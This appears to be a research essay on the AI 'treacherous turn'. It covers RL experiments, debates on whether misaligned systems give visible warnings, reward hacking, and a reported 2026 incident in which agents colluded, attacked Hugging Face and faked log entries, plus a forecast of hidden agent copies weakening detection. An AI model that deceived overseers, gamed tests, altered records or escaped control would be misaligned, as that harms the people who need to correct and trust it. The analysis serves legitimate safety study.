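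Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that Trazzi's agent had memorised one exact sequence of actions and failed completely if they moved its starting position. They therefore built a version of the environment with random positions, and changed the rewards so that killing the shopkeeper with the bow of light always earned more than delivering rupees. They then trained neural networks in this version.

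The turn never appeared, because once a network had learned to deliver rupees, it stopped exploring and never discovered the more rewarding plan. Ashcraft and colleagues suspect that the small penalty at each step and the rarity of important events made learning harder.

They then trained the behaviour deliberately. In four copies of the world, the agent never received the bow and earned reward only for delivering rupees. In four others, it had the bow from the start and earned reward only for killing the shopkeeper and using the machine. They also tried one variation with starting positions where the attack earned more reward, and another in which a network imitated a hand-written script. The table shows the percentage of 100 test episodes in which each agent did what it was trained to do.

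| Agent | Spares the shopkeeper without the bow | Attacks when it starts with the bow | Does both when the bow arrives midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both kinds of world | 100 | 100 | 88 |
| Same, with starts that favour attack | 100 | 97 | 75 |
| Trained to imitate the script | 100 | 98 | 89 |
| Hand-written script | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A network can therefore carry out a turn that it did not find by itself. The 88% figure is more interesting than the 100% figures because this agent had never received the bow partway through a training episode, and it combined two behaviours it had learned separately.

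Ashcraft and colleagues also repeated the absent-supervisor experiment. Their agent always took the short route when the supervisor was away and the long one when it was present. They did not count this as a true treacherous turn, because the agent had learned both behaviours directly in training, where the supervisor was present half the time. The same objection applies to DeepMind's agents, which learned their behaviours in the same way.

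### Trial and error in the open, or in imagination

People who discussed Trazzi's experiment online raised a broader objection. In a treacherous turn, an AI predicts that misbehaviour will benefit it before it does anything suspicious, but Trazzi's agent learned this only by attacking the shopkeeper repeatedly. One commenter thought the result was closer to a sordid stumble, the outcome the AI researcher Ben Goertzel expected, and Trazzi agreed.

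The objection applies to any agent that learns only from its own real attempts. An agent that has to attack people to learn whether doing so leads to reward will alarm them the first time it tries.

Another commenter suggested imagining that the first 1,999 episodes take place in Link's mind. A world model makes something like this possible. DreamerV3 already learns its policy from imagined sequences, so a similar agent could rehearse an attack thousands of times, and its designers would see only the final version.

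However, the imagined attempts would have to be accurate. A world model trained on data in which nobody ever shot a shopkeeper might predict nothing useful about the result of doing so, though it could perhaps generalise from related events, such as arrows breaking the blocks of ice in Link's world. Trazzi noted that an agent without direct experience would need another source of knowledge about supervisors, such as books. A system that learned from reward alone would lack such a source, so it would probably have to make some of its early attempts where its supervisors could see them.

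Selection can also produce hidden behaviour without planning or self-knowledge. *Treacherous turns in the wild* relays the story of Charles Ofria, a computer scientist who wanted to limit how fast his simulated organisms multiplied. His program tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing while it lasted. Fast reproducers were easy to detect at first, but deleting them favoured any that looked slow when tested. Developers who remove every agent that fails a test could create the same pressure.

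### The case for language agents

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, writing when GPT-4 was among the best models, argued that language agents avoid many of these failures. A language agent, in their sense, is a program built around a language model that stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. If a developer tells it to win the boat race, it has no reason to circle in a lagoon. It will collect only as many keys as it needs to open the chests. If it could confuse yellow lines with yellow gems, the developer can say which matters. People can also read its plans.

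They estimate how much this matters by starting from figures that Carlsmith published in 2021. These are the chances that safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI, that some systems will then seek power, that they will permanently disempower humanity, and that this would be an existential catastrophe:

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents lower the first three numbers. With modest reductions, the result is 0.2 × 0.49 × 0.2 × 0.95 ≈ 0.019, and with larger ones it is about 0.0005. They chose the reductions by judgement, so both results depend on how good their arguments for the reductions are.

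In that argument, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assume that the language model has no secret goals it could pursue through the agent, and they give two reasons. Nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent, and its weights don't change while the agent runs, so it could store a long-term plan only in memory files that people can read. The first reason no longer holds, because developers now train models to act as agents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini did foresee that developers might return to reinforcement learning, because they expected language agents to struggle with tasks that require practice or experiment.

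### Reinforcement learning comes back

When OpenAI announced o3, Nadav Brandes warned that reinforcement learning could undo the safety of language models. A model trained only to predict text learns to choose a likely next word, and has little reason to plan ahead or to become better than the people it imitates. Reinforcement learning rewards a whole sequence of words for its final result. This favours planning and any reasoning that leads to the right answer, whether or not the model writes that reasoning down honestly. Brandes was less worried about training on human ratings, which mostly makes a model more helpful without making it much more capable.

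One commenter agreed that this training makes a given model riskier, but preferred it to relying on a much larger model that works out answers internally. A small model that has learned to write out its steps may solve the same problems, and people can read at least some of its reasoning. Brandes replied that developers could have readable reasoning without this kind of reinforcement learning, and that less capable models would be an advantage. Byrnes, by contrast, excludes current language models from the warning in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, because he thinks they still work mainly by imitation.

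Reinforcement learning has brought specification gaming back, at least in programming. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that learned during reinforcement learning to cheat on tests of its programs. Its deceptive behaviour with tools increased over training, while that of a comparison model decreased. Yet the cheating model scored 0% on the study's main test of misalignment, so it had not become misaligned in every respect.

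*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studied whether developers can keep such cheating from spreading into other bad behaviour. The researchers used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which a model could pass by cheating. They trained models on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as compatible with good values, including one about the CoastRunners boat. The documents did not stop the cheating from leading to wider misalignment. More capable agents have since gone much further, and *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* counts the break-in by OpenAI's models during a 2026 security evaluation among the most egregious cases of this kind.

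Unlike the CoastRunners agent, which could not have known the purpose of its race, a language model has read enough about programming to know what a test is for. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini may be right that an agent given its goal in words will usually understand it. But training by reward can still teach the agent to do something else, and its understanding may then help it to cheat.

### What toy agents cannot show

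None of the game-playing agents tried to deceive its designers about its goals, but they had no way to do so. The shopkeeper in Trazzi's world never becomes suspicious, and DeepMind's supervisor has no beliefs for an agent to influence. An agent in these worlds can learn when an action leads to punishment, but not that a person would respond differently if they knew its goals.

The agents also had no way to discover that people could correct them. DeepMind's off switch ends an episode without changing the agent's goals, and training, which does change them, is not part of any of these worlds. A2C's use of the button and Rainbow's indifference are therefore both weak evidence about whether a more capable agent would resist retraining.

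Trazzi suggested training an agent with many different supervisors, so that it might learn a general rule of waiting until it is stronger whenever someone can punish it. In 2018 Trazzi knew of no learning algorithm that could generalise in this way. AdA has since learned to work out the rules of unfamiliar worlds within a few attempts, but its training included no such supervisor.

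## Whether agent-first systems would give visible warnings

Trazzi's game agent attacked the shopkeeper openly because it had no other way to learn that the attack would earn it a reward. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel disagree about whether a far more capable AI would also give a visible warning.

### Bostrom and Goertzel

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a scenario that begins with accidents: a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, and a military drone fires at civilians. As engineers make the systems smarter, accidents become rarer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general AI in a closed environment, where its behaviour improves as its intelligence grows. They let it out, and once it is strong enough it turns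 on them, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) divides the treacherous turn into three stages. A weak AI behaves well because it can do only simple things that people want. A smarter one realises that its values differ from people's and that they would reprogram it or shut it down if they knew, so it pretends to share their values. A very intelligent one takes control and stops pretending.

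In *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* (2016), Goertzel argues that an AI will probably adopt human values sincerely if people teach it those values through experience while its intelligence grows. An earlier version, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, argues that a system with little computing power to spare would find it easier to have values than to fake them, because lies soon get complicated. Similarly, people who live in a foreign culture often end up adopting its ways and not just pretending to. On this view, an AI with bad values would show them before it learned that people object to them and how to fake better ones. Baum and colleagues called this outcome the sordid stumble.

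Much of this argument doesn't apply to agent-first systems. Goertzel assumes human teachers and scarce computing power, and he sets aside pure reinforcement learning agents as too inefficient to learn human values. In *Superintelligence*, a review with the same title as Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) says the dangers Bostrom describes are specific to reward-maximising designs. Dreamer, Ineffable's superlearner and brain-like AGI are all designs of that kind. But his point about timing fits them better than the AI he had in mind, because an agent-first system would start without knowing what people object to.

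The two men therefore disagree mainly about how long an AI has bad aims that it can't yet hide. In one of Bostrom's examples, that period never occurs. An AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy, and for years it does this by giving helpful answers and earning money. Then it becomes clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Until then it had nothing to hide, because its goal and the sponsor's wishes had always required the same actions. Similarly, the CoinRun agent looked correct until someone moved the coin.

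Richard Loosemore, whose article prompted Goertzel's, thinks such an AI would have failed much earlier. He argues that if it knows nobody means electrodes by "happiness" and uses them anyway, it should also have disregarded what people meant in simpler tasks, for example by writing a sonnet when asked to stack blocks. This is a fair point about an AI that works by interpreting instructions. But an agent trained on reward does whatever has brought reward. Stacking blocks on request always brought reward, so the agent could pass every early test and still choose the electrodes.

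It also matters who is watching. Baum and colleagues point out that a clumsy liar can succeed if nobody looks hard, and a skilled one can fail if people do. In their risk model, the chance of catastrophe is a product of six probabilities. They set three of these to 1, which leaves the chance that people fail to contain the AI (P₃), the chance that they fail to give it safe goals (P₄), and the chance that it doesn't develop safe goals by itself (P₅):

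P = P₃ × P₄ × P₅

A stumble lowers the risk only to the extent that it helps people contain the AI. Suppose P₄ is 0.5 and P₅ is 0.8. If bad aims show so late that containment fails 90% of the time, the risk is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. If they show early and containment fails 30% of the time, the risk is 0.12.

### Four conditions for a useful warning

A visible failure helps people avoid a catastrophe only if four conditions hold:

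1. The system acts where people can see it.
2. It misbehaves before it can hide what it is doing or resist correction.
3. That period lasts long enough for people to notice.
4. People respond with more than a patch for the particular fault.

The order in which a system gains goals and knowledge mainly affects the second and third conditions. The first and fourth depend more on its developers. A simple calculation shows how the first three work together. If a system makes n revealing mistakes, and people recognise each one for what it is with probability d, independently of the others, then the chance that they recognise at least one is

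1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

Suppose a system makes one revealing mistake every 100 hours. In a two-week test, a single copy makes about three. If people recognise one mistake in ten, their chance of getting a warning is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If they watch closely enough to recognise half, the chance is about 88%. If customers use 100 copies, those copies make over 300 mistakes in the same two weeks, and a warning is almost certain even if people recognise only one in ten.

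| Condition | Dreamer-style agents in simulation | Superlearner | Brain-like AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts in view | Yes, but mostly of its own developers | Only its developers see the simulations | Perhaps only in a laboratory |
| Misbehaves before it can hide or resist | Yes, because it knows nothing about developers | Yes, until it learns about people | Probably, if it learns about its training late |
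| Period is long enough | Yes, it lasts as long as the agent stays in its game | Perhaps years of simulation, then a short period of reading | At most about two years after it first does anything impressive, if Byrnes is right |
| Response goes beyond a patch | Rarely, because the faults do no harm | Unknown | Byrnes doubts it |

Dreamer-style agents meet the first three conditions easily, but their failures are too minor to alarm anyone. Dreamer 4 practised only inside its world model, so it made its early mistakes there, but its developers could still watch many of them because the model can turn its predictions back into video.

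The superlearner has a less obvious problem with the first condition, which is that engineers might not recognise misbehaviour in a simulation without people. If the learner took every resource from the other learners, it would appear to be winning. Its indifference to others would be visible for years, but its developers might record it as progress. They could improve their chances of a warning by adding simulated people whose interests conflict with the reward and watching how the learner treats them.

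Brain-like AGI might start hiding things sooner. If Byrnes is right that it needs an innate interest in people, it could learn what people notice long before it learned that engineers can retrain it. It might then conceal particular acts, as a two-year-old hides a toy, while leaving plenty of evidence of its general aims.

### Learning badly before learning well

One reader of Byrnes's takeoff forecast hopes that systems of this kind will learn badly at first, and that people who watch one improve will finally take the danger seriously. There is good reason to expect the first part, because an agent that learns from reward becomes competent by making mistakes, and deception is a skill like any other. For years, children tell lies that adults see through, and DeepMind's gridworld agents must have crossed the forbidden square in front of the supervisor before penalties taught them not to. A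 language model may need fewer attempts to learn to deceive, because its training text describes many successful frauds.

An agent that doesn't know it has engineers can't stage a failure for them, so its failures are also more reliable evidence. Bostrom suggests that an advanced AI, by contrast, might malfunction on purpose, in some interesting or reassuring way. Engineers would shut it down, think they had learned something valuable, and trust their next system more, even though it might pursue the same goal.

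But a system that is already good at other things may not stay clumsy at deception for long. LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* notes that many different tasks reward general capability, while relatively few reward having exactly human goals. A superlearner might spend years outmanoeuvring other learners before it meets a person. Its first lies to people could then be bad, but it might need only a few attempts to improve, and it could simulate some of those with its world model. The argument for visible warnings is strongest for systems that are still weak at everything when they first meet people.

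### The debugging loop

Byrnes agrees that reinforcement learning agents misbehave visibly today. His first objection, in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, concerns how developers respond, which he calls the usual agent debugging loop. They train an agent, see what it does, and if they don't like the result, turn it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. For example, developers who wanted the CoastRunners boat to finish its race could reward it for passing points along the course, or delete the targets it was circling.

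He expects the loop to work well for quite a while, producing better demonstrations and larger profits even if nobody learns how to give an agent good goals. It fails when an agent can plan well enough in the real world to anticipate what its developers will do. An agent that expects them to switch it off can prepare by hiding its intentions, gathering resources and copying itself elsewhere. The developers would have trouble telling when this change took place, because a fault stops being visible whether they have fixed it or the agent has learned to hide it.

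The loop would also produce the misleading record in Bostrom's story. Suppose an agent has 20 faults and the developers' tests can reveal 15 of them. After enough rounds, the agent passes every test because the developers have fixed those 15, but it still has the five that the tests miss.

However, an agent can plan around its developers only if it knows about them. While an agent-first system lacks this knowledge, each round of the loop is a genuine test of its goals, and developers could use the time to correct them. That time helps only if their methods work, and Byrnes thinks that nobody yet has a method that would. Still, the loop would fail later in an agent-first system than in an equally capable one that had read about AI training.

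Repeated patches can also be a warning. If developers remove a fault and a similar one appears in each of the next ten versions, they have good evidence that something is wrong with how they set the agent's goals, even if each fault was trivial. They may also have a commercial reason to act, because an agent that games its rewards often does poor work. Byrnes would answer that a patched agent can be profitable for years. Whether developers look for the common cause probably depends on how much a delay would cost them.

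### Systems that nobody deploys

Byrnes's second objection is that a new kind of AI may never be in use while it is weak. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he gives several reasons:

- Until two years or less before superintelligence, the new systems would be less useful than today's language models, so few people would want them.
- They would need so little computing power that their developers would not have to earn money quickly to pay for more.
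- An engineer who could prepare the current version for customers could instead spend the time making a much better one.
- Safety or ethical concerns might delay a release, and developers would want time to study the system first.

He doubts that even the developers would make much use of the system. He thinks superintelligence may well arrive while they are still testing and exploring it, and that it will most likely escape onto the internet in a world much like today's. In that case, a few copies would run for a few weeks and, by the calculation above, make a handful of revealing mistakes.

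If the developers noticed a mistake, they would face a dilemma about whether to tell anyone. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups could train such a system once they knew how, so news of the method would speed up its development and leave no time to act on the warning. Keeping quiet would prevent public assessments of the risk and most outside safety research. A warning about a language model creates less of this problem because only a few companies can afford to train the strongest ones.

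Byrnes's reasons depend on his view that the new systems will be cheap to train and useless until late in their development. If early versions are inefficient, as Greenblatt expects, their developers will need large computing clusters and investors, and will therefore need a product to sell. Ineffable has large investors and a Google Cloud deal, so it seems to face some financial pressure. Byrnes allows that an early version might be used profitably in robotics, where customers would see any bad behavior.

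He also accepts that developers could slow down on purpose. This would require excellent secrecy and a group far ahead of its rivals that gave up its lead to test each step. He thinks slowing down could gain months at best. Those months may still be useful, since he expects a full training run to take only a couple of weeks. In three months the group could do six runs in a row, compare the results and look for when the system began to treat its overseers differently.

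Finally, a system can give a warning without being on sale. Developers who test it in a realistic setting and watch closely may see the same mistakes that customers would. Tests can also go wrong in ways the public hears about, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of language-model agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant each agent to work in isolation, but many of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found each other.

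Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what followed. The three, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

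The agents were mostly looking for clues on Hugging Face about how an automated scorer worked, rather than trying to steal answers. They had already worked out how to produce the answer to any of their tasks, but they wrongly believed the scorer would check whether they had obtained it through the intended weakness. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. They joined the attack even though they realised it was unethical and outside their instructions.

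These agents had learned from human text, so they followed the knowledge-first order. They knew about scorers, tests and the people who run them, and were skilled enough to tamper with records. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' data showed clear interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained faked entries, all apparently small trials. The attack still became public. In the cases the investigators saw, agents that discussed altering records wanted to fool the scorer, not people, and did not seem interested in disguising their written reasoning.

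The second condition was therefore met because the agents were trying to pass a test within days and people were not the audience they were guarding against, not because of ignorance. Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, thinks they could easily have been much stealthier if they had focused on human investigators. An agent-first system might give less warning than these agents did if it made its mistakes in a private simulation where nobody counted them as mistakes. So knowing whether a system gained goals or self-knowledge first is not enough to predict whether people will see it fail.

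The attack is also evidence that systems can give warnings before they are deployed. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. But this warning required a huge number of copies, several days and a victim outside the company, and a small group testing one brain-like system might have none of these.

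Even after the attack, it was hard to work out what the agents had done. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. The attack was a warning that people could hardly miss, but agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, about two months earlier, and this might have served as an earlier warning.

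OpenAI published its own technical report on the attack and its response on the same day as the outside investigators, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. Stronger barriers around the next test would be a patch, as the fourth condition uses the term, because they would leave the agents as willing to cheat as before.

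Cotra calls the attack a major warning shot and fears it may be the last clear one. She wrote in August that within six months the strongest agents would probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. Such a group could bring in newer models, weaken the systems meant to detect it and slowly gain control of the company's research. She is extrapolating from one large jump in behaviour, which may not be repeated. But her forecast describes how a system that has just given a warning could stop acting openly enough to give another.

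A public warning can also direct attention to the wrong systems. Byrnes complained in 2025 that campaigns against AI concentrate on language models, which lets researchers who want to replace those models present their own work as safer. He thinks most of these researchers sincerely believe it is. An attack by language-model agents makes it easier to argue that other designs are safer, even those that would learn from reward alone.
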